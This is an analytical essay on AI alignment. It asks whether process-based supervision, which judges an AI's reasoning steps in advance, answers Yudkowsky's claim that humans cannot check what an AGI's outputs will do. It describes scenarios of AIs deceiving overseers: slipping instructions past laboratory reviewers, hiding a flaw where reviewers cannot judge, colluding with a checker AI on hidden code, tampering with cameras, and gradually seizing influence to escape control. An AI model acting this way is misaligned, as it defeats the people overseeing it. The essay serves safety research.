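# Process-based supervision as a reply to the claim that an AGI's consequences cannot be checked

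## Yudkowsky's claim that humans cannot check what an AGI's outputs will do

In process-based supervision, people train or check an artificial intelligence by judging its reasoning steps or proposed actions in advance, instead of scoring the results. People are interested in this method partly because they worry that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI at least as capable as humans across most intellectual work, might produce plans whose results nobody can foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has stated an especially strong form of that worry.

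In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. MIRI later posted a lightly revised version on its website. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, by the pseudonymous reviewer lc, still describes the list as the most authoritative account Yudkowsky has given of his views. The list rests on two ideas. The first is that an AI of any intelligence can have any goal, so an intelligent AI need not be kind. The second is that nearly every goal gives an AI reasons to collect resources, improve itself and appear friendly until it is sure of winning. Alignment, the effort to give an AI goals that people can live with, is therefore necessary and, in Yudkowsky's view, very hard. Several of the lethalities concern whether people could do without alignment by checking what an AI proposes and approving only what is safe.

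### Lethality 29 and the air conditioner

Lethality 29 is two sentences long. Yudkowsky observes that an AGI's outputs pass through the real world, which people do not fully know, before they have their consequences. He concludes that humans "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What an output does depends on facts about the world it acts on.
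2. Humans lack many of those facts.
3. A person who inspects an output can use only what humans know.
4. So inspection cannot establish that the effects will be good.

An AGI's output may be a piece of advice, a program or a design. In the story Yudkowsky usually tells about an AI takeover, it is a set of DNA sequences. The AGI emails them to a commercial laboratory, the laboratory ships back proteins, and someone who doesn't know who the customer is mixes them in a beaker. Anybody could read the sequences, but reading them is little help to someone who can't work out the chemistry of what the proteins will do once mixed.

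Yudkowsky concludes only that an inspector cannot clear an AGI's output as safe. He does not infer from this that its effects will be bad, and an inspector might well catch a crude poison.

In lethality 36, Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown the correct design would still not understand why the air comes out cold. They could follow the drawing, in which a motor compresses a gas, the hot gas gives up its heat through a coil outside the house, the gas then expands and turns cold, and a fan blows the room's air across the cold pipe. But they would not know that compressing a gas heats it, that letting it expand cools it, or that electricity can turn a motor, and the design depends on all three facts. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses the same example with a tenth-century person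 who hits upon the exact blueprint by luck and still does not expect it to cool anything. That person's own ideas for cooling a house, such as leading a stream through the living room, come from the physics of the time.

The example is about failing to recognise a good machine, whereas lethality 29 concerns harm, but people can fail to recognise harm too. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and a medieval inspector could not have told from the drawing that the machine was dangerous or that it would cool anything. A physics lesson would have helped with both, but the Arbital entry leaves open whether a superintelligence would have solutions that humans could not understand even if taught.

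In lethality 36, the domain Yudkowsky means is the human mind. People understand their own brains poorly, and he cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how oddly a brain can respond to a stimulus. An output therefore acts on the person inspecting it as well as on the rest of the world. In a note to lethality 10, he guesses that a much smarter AGI could probably escape human control just by producing outputs for humans to look at. If so, even careful reading exposes the inspector to the output's effects, and isolating the AI from everything except its human operators works only while the AI is fairly weak.

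The premise that humans lack the relevant facts is stronger in some domains than in others. *Strong uncontainability* gives examples on both sides. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, but human psychology is complicated and has surprised people before. There is also the historical argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, and that nobody has shown the present generation to be the first to know all the true laws of the universe. Lethality 29 is weakest for outputs that stay within a well-understood domain, but few plans that change the world would do so.

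In lethality 28, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI searches possibilities that humans do not, so they cannot list in advance what it might do and prepare for each item. He had already named this condition in *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015). Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A novice cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but knows that it will not upset the board. At tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. An AGI acts in a much larger space. *Real is rich* points out that even in a chess game between two people, a player could bribe the referees, drug the opponent or sabotage the cameras. Still, a person who failed to foresee an option might judge it correctly once shown it, and Yudkowsky needs lethality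 29 to rule that out.

Few specialists have disputed these parts of the list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports the opinions of eight alignment researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind on each item. Lethalities 28 and 36 are among the nine they agreed with most. One of the two who commented on lethality 29 agreed strongly, arguing that in most important domains some consequences are hard to observe or to trace to a cause.

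### Checkable outputs and the pivotal act

People might respond by using an AGI only for outputs they can check and discarding the rest. Yudkowsky's answer, lethality 30, relies on the idea of a pivotal act, his term for a large action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He thinks such an act is necessary because others will soon catch up with the first builder. He estimates that two years after the first builder becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and a builder that has kept to small, safe tasks will have stopped none of them. His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the real act would need to be.

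In lethality 30, Yudkowsky argues that humans cannot check an AGI output strong enough to save the world. Humans cannot perform a pivotal act now, or they would not need an AGI for it. An AGI that can perform one must therefore know something they do not, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the world they want. People without that knowledge cannot work out everything else those actions will bring about. He also argues that if you can trace all the effects of an AI's actions before it acts, it must be much weaker than a human in that domain, because you could not do this for an unaligned person as clever as yourself who was trying to fool you.

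Yudkowsky argues that an AGI is useful because it knows things that people do not, and that its outputs are hard to check for the same reason. Opponents dispute the step from "we could not have found this plan" to "we cannot check it". The DeepMind researchers were divided over lethality 30.

Many also reject the pivotal act as a framing of the problem. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who published a reply to the list in the same month, thinks that AIs of limited power could lower the risk in less dramatic ways. Most of the DeepMind respondents agree that somebody must end the period of acute danger, but not that a small group must do it through one decisive, unilateral action.

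### The first critical try

Engineers who cannot predict what a design will do can often build it and watch. Machine learning relies on this. The system produces an output, trainers score it, and an algorithm adjusts the system towards better scores. In lethality 10 Yudkowsky objects that nobody can train an AI this way on outputs that kill, deceive or corrupt the trainers. They have to train systems too weak to do great harm and hope that the good behaviour carries over to systems strong enough to do it. Researchers call this kind of change a distributional shift, because the situations the system meets in use differ from those in its training.

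Lethality 3 is why a failure to carry over would be so dangerous. At some point people will run the first system so capable that everyone dies if its alignment has failed. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try. The system need not have permission to do anything dangerous. One of his examples is an AI that gets onto the internet without authorisation and pays a human to combine the ingredients of a weapon-like technology. People can learn from earlier failures, but nobody would survive a failure on the first critical try to learn from it. Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the danger to having to succeed on that try. With unlimited retries, he writes, humanity would discover within a hundred years which ideas work.

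Lethalities 3, 10 and 29 together pose a dilemma. Yudkowsky holds that people cannot check whether an AGI's output is safe before they act on it, and checking afterwards is too late.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and argued from the history of space probes. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve and built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness. The engineers knew the relevant physics, but no test chamber on Earth could have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. In 1982, controllers sent the Viking 1 lander new software to spare its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer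 receive any signals, including ones to correct the mistake.

A space probe behaves the same whether or not engineers are testing it, but an AI may not. A weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win a fight with humanity, so its good conduct is poor evidence of what it would do if it could win. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

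Critics tend to accept that there will be a first critical try, but think people can learn more before it than Yudkowsky allows. Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), ties the idea to the first moment when AIs could disempower all humans if they tried. He notes that people may catch AIs attempting to take over before then and learn from it, and that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where less is at stake. One of the DeepMind researchers asked why trainers should count on behaviour carrying over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, when they could optimise for what they want under the dangerous conditions. That would work only if people could survive their mistakes under those conditions, and Yudkowsky denies this in lethality 3.

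The reviewer lc has a better objection. lc argues that techniques that aligned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, do not have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers need only get safely from each model to the next, and those steps are small. As of 2026, Yudkowsky thinks one step will be large. He considers the change from AIs that could not kill everyone to AIs that could far greater than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn on weaker systems still holds on stronger ones, and neither can measure this in advance.

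### The limits of the argument

Yudkowsky thinks aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But they don't have the textbook, or the time and retries to write it themselves. He would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he claims that the techniques people actually have will not give them even that much assurance in time.

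The argument also concerns systems that are more capable than people in the domain at hand and whose goals may be bad. Patients accept treatments they cannot evaluate from doctors they have reason to trust, and a plan that nobody could follow would be less alarming if it came from an AGI that people had good reason to think was aligned. Inspection can work well for weak systems, and lethality 29 is consistent with a programmer being able to review code she could have written herself.

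Yudkowsky does not say at what point between those cases humans can no longer check outputs by inspecting them. lc complains that the list relies heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence" without indicating how capable a system people could build before present methods fail. The threshold matters a great deal if Christiano and the DeepMind researchers are right about pivotal acts, because outputs that humans can check might then be strong enough to help.

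In lethality 29, Yudkowsky argues against judging an output by its consequences. He argues separately, in lethalities 27, 31 and 32, against relying on an AI's visible thoughts or conduct. The other DeepMind researcher who commented on lethality 29 mostly agreed with it, but thought that people who cannot evaluate the consequences directly may be able to evaluate them by evaluating the reasoning.

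## The reply that humans should check the reasoning instead

That comment is one line in a survey from August 2022, but the method behind it is older than lethality 29, which Yudkowsky published that June. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, in which they explained why Ought was building AI systems whose individual steps people can judge. They were worried that AIs trained on results would learn to fake good results. Ought describes the post as having "almost no new ideas" and gives most of the credit for any new ones to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

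The DeepMind researchers later made the connection with Yudkowsky's argument. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* also lists process-based feedback twice as work to pursue, once as a way to limit AIs that have bad goals and choose actions for their consequences, and once as existing work that the team wants to expand.

### From outcomes to process

Ought places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers train a fully outcome-based system as a whole, on a score for its final results. For a fully process-based system, they divide the task into parts that people understand, and they supervise the reasoning steps directly.

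MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned go, chess and shogi without human games or the rules, is near the outcome-based end of the spectrum. One of its networks turns the board into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state, and a third estimates who is winning and what to play. Training adjusts all three together towards whatever wins, so although the predicting network looks like a model of the game, nothing forces it to represent the game in a way a person could follow. The layers inside any neural network are like this to some degree, which is why Ought describes a spectrum and not two separate kinds of system.

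People often trust a process before they have seen any results. The James Webb Space Telescope is the example closest to lethality 29. It had to unfold itself far from Earth, where nobody could go to repair it. Engineers and astronomers still expected it to work, because they understood the deployment plan and the telescope's modules. Ought's post appeared less than four months after the launch, and the telescope successfully began its scientific work that July.

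Mars Observer and Viking 1 show that engineers can also miss a flaw in a plan they understand. The Webb engineers had tested many parts on the ground, so they relied partly on outcomes and reasoned from those tests to a deployment they could not fully rehearse. A bigger difference from Yudkowsky's case is that Webb's designers wanted the telescope to work, while an unaligned AGI might write a plan with a flaw that it hoped the reviewers would miss.

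Archaeologists have even less evidence, since they can never see when someone made the first stone tools. They date the sediment around a tool from its iron-bearing minerals, which preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when the layer formed. They trust the date because they trust each step in that argument.

Ought's most detailed example is a review of the scientific literature for someone deciding whether to take iron supplements:

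1. Clarify the question, including what kind of iron, what benefits the person hopes for and how they will decide.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Ask whether each study addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard every study that fails any of these tests.
5. Combine the remaining studies into an answer that explains the evidence.
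6. If none remain, loosen the question and go back to step 2.

Ought admits that this is far from a great process. Still, a supervisor can check whether a paper reports a randomised trial without already knowing whether iron supplements help. How the person feels after taking the iron would be poor evidence of its effect.

Researchers call this way of splitting up a task, into short subtasks that each make sense independently, factored cognition. Ought considers it the fundamental problem in building process-based systems. Once developers have split a task, they can collect human demonstrations of each subtask, or human ratings of an AI's attempts, and train on those. The designer can split the task in advance, or an AI can split it as it goes along, since splitting a task is another subtask that people can demonstrate and rate.

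In a process-based question-answering system, separate networks turn questions into web searches, pick out relevant extracts and shorten long answers, and each learns from human feedback on its own job. Developers can easily undo this split through training. Ought puts OpenAI's WebGPT partway along the spectrum between process-based and outcome-based systems because it learned to search in ways that led to highly rated final answers. Anyone can read its searches, but training rewarded them for the answers they led to, whether or not the searches themselves were sensible.

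Ought also describes three ways to build a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser makes decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, trains on the company's later returns, and learns to prefer whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each one thoroughly. A mixed adviser imitates decisions that people chose in advance, but when several look about equally good, an opaque predictor of long-term results picks among them.

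Suppose one decision would raise returns by misleading customers in a way the supervisor has not noticed. Training on returns teaches the outcome-based adviser to make that decision. Nothing in the process-based adviser's training favors it over an honest decision that looks just as good to the supervisor, but the mixed adviser's predictor does favor it.

### Why Ought prefers process

Ought's case begins with tasks that have no outcome data. Anyone training an AI to forecast the effects of a vaccine over thirty years would have to wait thirty years for each score, and policy, long-range planning and alignment research have a similar problem. Developers get results quickly when they train an AI to keep people watching videos, design toxic molecules or persuade someone in a short conversation. Developers who can train only on outcomes will therefore get AIs that are better at these tasks than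 at helping society to cope with them. Yudkowsky's first critical try is an extreme case of a task without outcome data.

Ought also argues for process-based supervision on safety grounds. Nobody can write a score for "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use a stand-in, and no stand-in fully separates what is good from what seems good. Sooner or later, a capable AI will find it easier to raise the score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. If developers instead include each component because they have a good argument that it will do its job, they don't need to look at outcomes, and the AI has no outcome measure to game. Ought calls this "safety by construction", though it concludes only that developers may be able to avoid the failure.

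### The premise in dispute

Someone who accepts Ought's method can agree that people cannot predict a plan's consequences by inspecting the plan. They would reject Yudkowsky's unstated premise that people must predict the consequences this way before they can responsibly approve the plan. Astronomers came to trust the Webb telescope because they knew the reasons for each part of its design, not because they inspected the finished telescope and predicted what it would do.

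A physics lesson would help the thirteenth-century inspector in the same way, since he could test each claim before relying on it. Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) gives a modern version of the contrast. An AI asked to design a much cheaper solar panel might return incomprehensible software and minute instructions for factory workers, and justify them only by pointing out that its instructions have worked before. Or it might explain the engineering so well that a team of readers could construct the rest of the process themselves. Those readers would know things that humans had not known before, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument that inspectors are limited to what humans already know.

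A supervisor who approves a plan because of its reasoning is making four assumptions:

- Each step makes sense by itself. This holds for checking whether a study is a randomised trial, but a step in a long project may be sensible only in the light of everything that came before it.
- Sound steps add up to a sound whole, even though two harmless actions can do harm together.
- The supervisors are competent to judge every step, and notice when one is missing.
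- Little of the computation that matters is hidden. Otherwise the supervisor may approve steps that have little to do with why the AI chose the plan.

Ought wants to limit hidden computation, both the amount of opaque processing between steps and the amount of unreadable information that an AI can carry from one step to the next. Ought argues that an AI is most likely to end up with an unintended goal when it can conceal extensive knowledge, as if it had privately developed new branches of science. Ought regards its approach as complementary to interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a network. The better developers are at splitting tasks, the less they have to rely on interpretability.

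### Karnofsky's version

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposes a form of process-based supervision that does not require developers to limit hidden computation. He suggests that a fictional company that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year might train some deliberately limited systems. Trainers would ask such a system for a plan that looks good to humans, and reward the system if the plan made sense to them, regardless of how well the plan eventually worked.

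Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was at first unconvinced. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) he imagines an AI working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars. It repeatedly thinks, prints out its next step, and carries it out. Each printout is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw, even though the printouts look like a process, and the AI might have spent that time planning an escape. Byrnes supposed that the proposal must depend, without saying so, on limiting the unseen thinking.

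After an exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes concluded that this might be true of Ought's version of process-based supervision but was not true of Karnofsky's. In Karnofsky's version, an AI could brainstorm unseen for five hours and then propose to send an email, and its training would still count as process-based as long as it had no access to the internet or to people during those hours.

As Byrnes reconstructs the method, the AI thinks in a box, an environment from which it cannot send data or talk to anyone, though it may have a stored copy of the internet. To act outside the box, it has to propose a step, such as an email that a simple script could send. Usually the script sends the email. Occasionally auditors stop the process and judge how reasonable the step looks without carrying it out, perhaps by comparing it with alternatives from the AI. Their verdict is then used to train the AI,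 but the training adjusts only the thinking since the previous step, so no training signal passes through a real-world action and its results.

Karnofsky wrote in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies* that the AI does not have to be in a box and can do whatever it likes, as long as auditors rate its steps without knowing how they will turn out. Byrnes answered with the example of an AI with open internet access that breaks into a website to read a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs. The AI uses the book to propose a better first step, and the auditors unknowingly reward the break-in. Karnofsky replied that trainers could block browsing just while the AI generates the alternatives for the auditors to compare. That would prevent the problem only if the audited step did not benefit from an earlier break-in, so Byrnes's box is safer.

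The method is meant to keep an AI from learning to seize influence. An AI trained on profits might gain a little influence by improper means, without anyone noticing, and do better at its task as a result. Training would reinforce what it did, and over many rounds the AI would grow bolder and better at hiding until it could escape control. In Karnofsky's version, seizing influence earns no reward because the auditors never score what it leads to. The AI could still manipulate the process of a person reading and approving a plan, but nothing else, and Karnofsky considers that process relatively simple. Yudkowsky has less confidence in that person, for the reasons he gives in lethality 36.

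The training encourages the AI to make its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expects its explanations to become more elaborate, then manipulative, and even false where the auditors cannot check them. He accepts Karnofsky's view that this is much less dangerous than training an AI to seize power. But it seriously weakens process-based supervision as an answer to lethality 29, because the auditors can judge a plan only by how it looks. They can approve a plan without knowing what it will do, and if it turns out badly, the outcome does not affect the training.

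Karnofsky claims less for the method than Ought does for its own. He told Byrnes that the benefit is "pretty much just that you aren't differentially reinforcing dangerous behavior", and that he hopes an AI may not develop behaviour that nobody has reinforced. Byrnes agrees that the method avoids training an AI to seek power in this way, but thinks it doesn't solve the harder case, in which an AI behaves well throughout training and turns on people once it expects to succeed. The idea is now called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), and researchers have tested it in experiments.

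Both versions of process-based supervision seem to appear in the DeepMind survey. The researcher who hoped to judge consequences by evaluating reasoning needed something like Ought's version, in which the supervisor can see the reasoning. Karnofsky's version is enough for the team's other aim, which was to limit AIs that pursue consequences.

### Approval-directed agents

Both versions go back to Christiano's work in the 2010s, and Karnofsky and Ought both give him most of the credit. Christiano imagined a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such an AI approval-directed, in contrast to a goal-directed one. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays the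 move Hugh would think best.

Karnofsky's auditors have the same role as Hugh when they rate a step before anyone carries it out. Ought's version is closer to Christiano's further suggestion that Arthur could also base his internal decisions, such as which calculation to do next, on what Hugh would approve of.

It matters whether Arthur's plans are rated by Hugh as he is now or as he will be later. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), also by Byrnes, explains this with an argument from the researcher Abram Demski. If Arthur tries to maximise Hugh's eventual rating, he has a reason to brainwash Hugh, because a brainwashed Hugh would give top marks. If Arthur goes by what Hugh thinks now, that plan scores badly, because Hugh does not want to be brainwashed.

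Byrnes, still following Demski, describes two difficulties. An AI would probably have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for people to read. It would therefore need a learned imitation of Hugh, which might differ from the real Hugh. The AI would also be limited by what Hugh knows. While inventing a new kind of nanotechnology, it might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, and Hugh could not rate that plan because he would not know what it meant.

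Christiano had recognised that the AI, Arthur, could make decisions no better than those of the less capable of Arthur and his overseer, Hugh. He proposed improving Hugh along with Arthur by letting Hugh use AI help when deciding what to approve, so that Hugh would need to be only slightly more capable than Arthur. Byrnes still sees promise in approval-directed agents but doubts that the algorithms Christiano proposed for building them would work very well.

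## Whether a plan beyond human ability can be checked step by step

Suppose an AGI offers a plan for making the world safe, split into steps with a reason for each. If humans can check every step, the plan uses nothing they could not learn. If one step depends on a fact they cannot check, supervision fails at that step, even if they judge the others well. In lethality 30, Yudkowsky in effect claims that any plan strong enough to matter contains a step humans cannot check.

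The first possibility still leaves room for useful plans. People could learn many things they do not yet know, and a plan made entirely of such things might still take them decades to find on their own. Supporters of process-based supervision need only some of these plans to be strong enough to end the danger, but Yudkowsky denies that any are.

His comparison, in MIRI's text, with an unaligned human "as smart as yourself and trying to fool you" does not depend on superhuman knowledge. A case from software supports him. In 2024 someone added a back door to xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, after about two years of useful contributions that had won the maintainer's trust. Anyone could download and inspect the files. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door by investigating why logging in to a machine took half a second longer than it should have. With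 an AGI, people might not live to trace an effect back to its cause. The xz maintainer was an overworked volunteer, though, and a team of dedicated reviewers might have done better.

### Verification and generation

Christiano answered lethality 30 in the nineteenth disagreement on his June 2022 list. He thinks the lethality is probably wrong, because people in practically every field of research and development find it much easier to verify a solution than to generate one. An engineer, for example, can recognise a better design than any she would have thought of. If that holds for alignment research, people could tell whether an AI's work was good even if they could not have done it themselves.

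John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly mistaken about this. He traces the intuition to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Verification is easier than generation for those problems, but Wentworth thinks most real problems lie outside the class. His counterexample is programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Anybody can write one, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts. However, a supervisor doesn't have to judge every program. She can reject any program that lacks a proof that it halts, and do the same with plans. This helps only if some sufficiently powerful plan comes with a demonstration that people can follow.

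Wentworth also expects that if he picked a random thing in his house, such as his chair or his refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would find it worse than it needed to be in some way he would have paid to avoid. He and Christiano once argued at length about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow air out of the house and so draw warm air in through the gaps, but a buyer standing in front of the cold vent seldom notices, even though, unlike the thirteenth-century inspector, he lives among people who know the physics.

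Wentworth's critics reply that someone who cannot find the faults in a chair would have even more trouble making a better one, so verification is still easier than generation. They are probably right, but verification can be easier than generation and still be too unreliable for safety. In ordinary research, a plausible bad idea leads to a failed experiment. With an AGI's plan, Wentworth's argument holds if people find it hard to verify even one property that they must get right to survive.

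People may also underestimate how much work verification takes because somebody else has already done it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning which attacks to look for. Christiano still thinks that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one.

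The two sides also disagree about how often a convincing proposal is a good one. Wentworth argues that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page alignment proposals that would convince a human reader would work, so an AI that searches for convincing proposals will nearly always return a bad one. Christiano objects that the same argument would also count against human authors. He concedes that fooling the reader is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he expects this to reverse quickly once the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth replies that human authors can examine the thinking that led them to a proposal, and that presenting a whole false train of thought is harder than presenting a false conclusion. An AI's thinking, he says, may be so unlike ours that it would find it easier to invent reasoning that humans can follow than to actually reason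 that way.

In lethality 30, Yudkowsky claims that an AI people can fully check must be much weaker than they are. By April 2026 the reviewer lc could compare this claim with working systems, and thought it seemed plainly wrong. He found AI models much better than he was at security research. They could quickly read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases, yet they did almost nothing that he would not have understood if they had narrated it to him. The models were stronger than lc because they were fast and tireless rather than because they had secret knowledge, which is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim.

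But those models were not trying to fool him, and he added that the benefits of narration would have to outweigh its drawbacks. One commenter replied that humans might need months or years to understand a design for nanomachines that destroy GPUs, and would also have to establish that the machines would attack only GPUs, not people or the AGI's off switch.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has clearer examples of work that people could not do unaided but can check. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The question was whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue without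 making any triple all one colour. The computer showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included. Its proof filled about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read, and a separate program checked it.

A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step obeys fixed rules. The person who runs it does not need to understand why the proof works, and a hostile author gains nothing by being persuasive. Results like this show that people can sometimes check what they could not have found. They also show that a checker can be much less capable than the author, provided that the rules for a valid step are complete and the author cannot change them.

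A plan that acts on the world lacks both advantages. Its premises are claims about proteins, governments and people, which rest on measurements that may be wrong. Nobody has defined "good consequences" precisely enough for a program to check. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. He could confirm every inference and still not know whether to believe the conclusion, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

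Proofs about software come closer to the real world. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone, Gernot Heiser and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof that the core of an operating system behaves as its specification requires. They had to assume that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, worked correctly. Under those assumptions, the proof provides a guarantee about software that people run. A plan made of such parts would be safer, but the guarantee doesn't cover what people use the software to do.

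### Recognising the useful step

Even if a supervisor approves only harmless steps, the project can still make no progress. Byrnes makes this point about Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, which never rewards the AI for the project's success. He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes that the world will end as soon as they press Send on an email, and that their boss will grade it at the gates of heaven. The employee would care a great deal about how the email looked, but not at all about whether it helped.

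Suppose the AI is designing an aircraft and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The auditor can easily see that the email is safe to send. But for the project to succeed, she must also recognize it as the only one of a thousand or a million similar proposals that moves the design forward, because the AI isn't trying to move it forward. To do that, she needs to know metallurgy, aerospace engineering and everything the AI has worked out about this aircraft. Byrnes expects that she would have to redo much of the project to learn all this.

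His other example is move 37 of the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Go experts said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing the way AlphaGo did. An auditor who rewarded moves that looked good to a strong human would have trained AlphaGo not to play move 37. Byrnes thinks long audits with AI help would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

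Ought's version of process-based supervision handles the bolts example better, because the AI has to present the reasoning that led to the email. The go move is harder to handle this way, because AlphaGo could not state reasons for its moves. In both examples, the AI is weak because its supervisors can only reward what they understand, which indirectly supports Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI people could fully check would be weak.

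### Harmless steps with a harmful sum

Long plans also give small errors many chances to occur. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and each step still has a 1% chance of containing an undetected flaw after review. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the plan contains at least one is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A second reviewer who caught nine in ten of the remaining flaws would cut that to about 10%.

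An adversary who chooses where to put the flaw breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose the supervisors judge 99 of the 100 steps perfectly but cannot judge the other one. An honest planner will probably get that step right anyway, but a dishonest one will put the flaw there and succeed every time. Adding a second reviewer who cannot judge that step either will not help.

A plan can also be dangerous without any flawed step. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, illustrates this in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) with a story about an AI whose developers have trained it to stop whenever it starts thinking about deceiving them. The AI is sending experiments to a biology laboratory and notices that longer instructions cause longer delays. The delays occur because humans read the instructions, but the AI has learned not to think about that. It infers that a very long message might stall the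 laboratory for 200 years.

When the AI tries to work out what causes the delays, its training against deception keeps interrupting it. A part of the AI that monitors for stuck thoughts tries a method that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract network of points and connections, then searches the network for a solution. The solution is to send about a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday, which happens to get the instructions past the reviewers. Soares argues that developers could not train away the useful habit of looking at a problem from another angle without crippling the AI.

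Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific, and offers it only as an illustration. The filter that failed in the story was automatic and had never been exposed to the abstract version of the problem. A human supervisor who read the translation might have done better, because the network included points for the individual operators and numbers for how carefully each one checked the AI's work. But she would have had to read that step with the whole plan in mind. Under factored cognition, supervisors judge each step by itself, and the story is a warning against relying on that alone.

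### AI help for the checker

Most supporters of step-by-step checking expect AI to help the supervisor. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2022, doubted that unaided humans could reject every bad alignment proposal from an AI. He was more hopeful that humans with AI assistants would be better at evaluating such proposals than at producing them.

In December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture raised an objection with Christiano. He imagined an AI assistant that can judge plans reaching a day ahead. The AI that makes the plans then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which the assistant and the humans approve. Christiano asked why only the planner would have improved. In his design, the planner and the assistant are parts of the same network and learn from the same data, so whatever teaches one to see years ahead should also teach the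 other.

He accepts that this can fail. His research at the time concerned cases in which the planner implicitly understands something about a plan but the assistant does not use that knowledge when it answers questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in 2021, describes an AI that guards a diamond and might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be in place. The tampering could be too sophisticated for people to understand, even after long study with AI help. At least for such cases, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that inspection is not enough.

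Yudkowsky also worries, in lethality 35, that the assistant might side with the planner. He imagines one AI that secretly wants staples designing nanomachines, and another that secretly wants paperclips checking the design. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design. It could also hide code for a new superintelligence in the design, to divide the universe between them. The commitment works only between AIs clever enough to verify it, which according to MIRI's text rules out those at human level. Weaker assistants may therefore be more trustworthy, but they will also miss more flaws.

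Some researchers hope to keep AI assistants honest by having them debate. One AI defends an answer, the other attacks it, and they break the disagreement into smaller and smaller questions until a human can judge. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious difficulty with this in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can give a long argument that must contain an error, although neither debater can find it.

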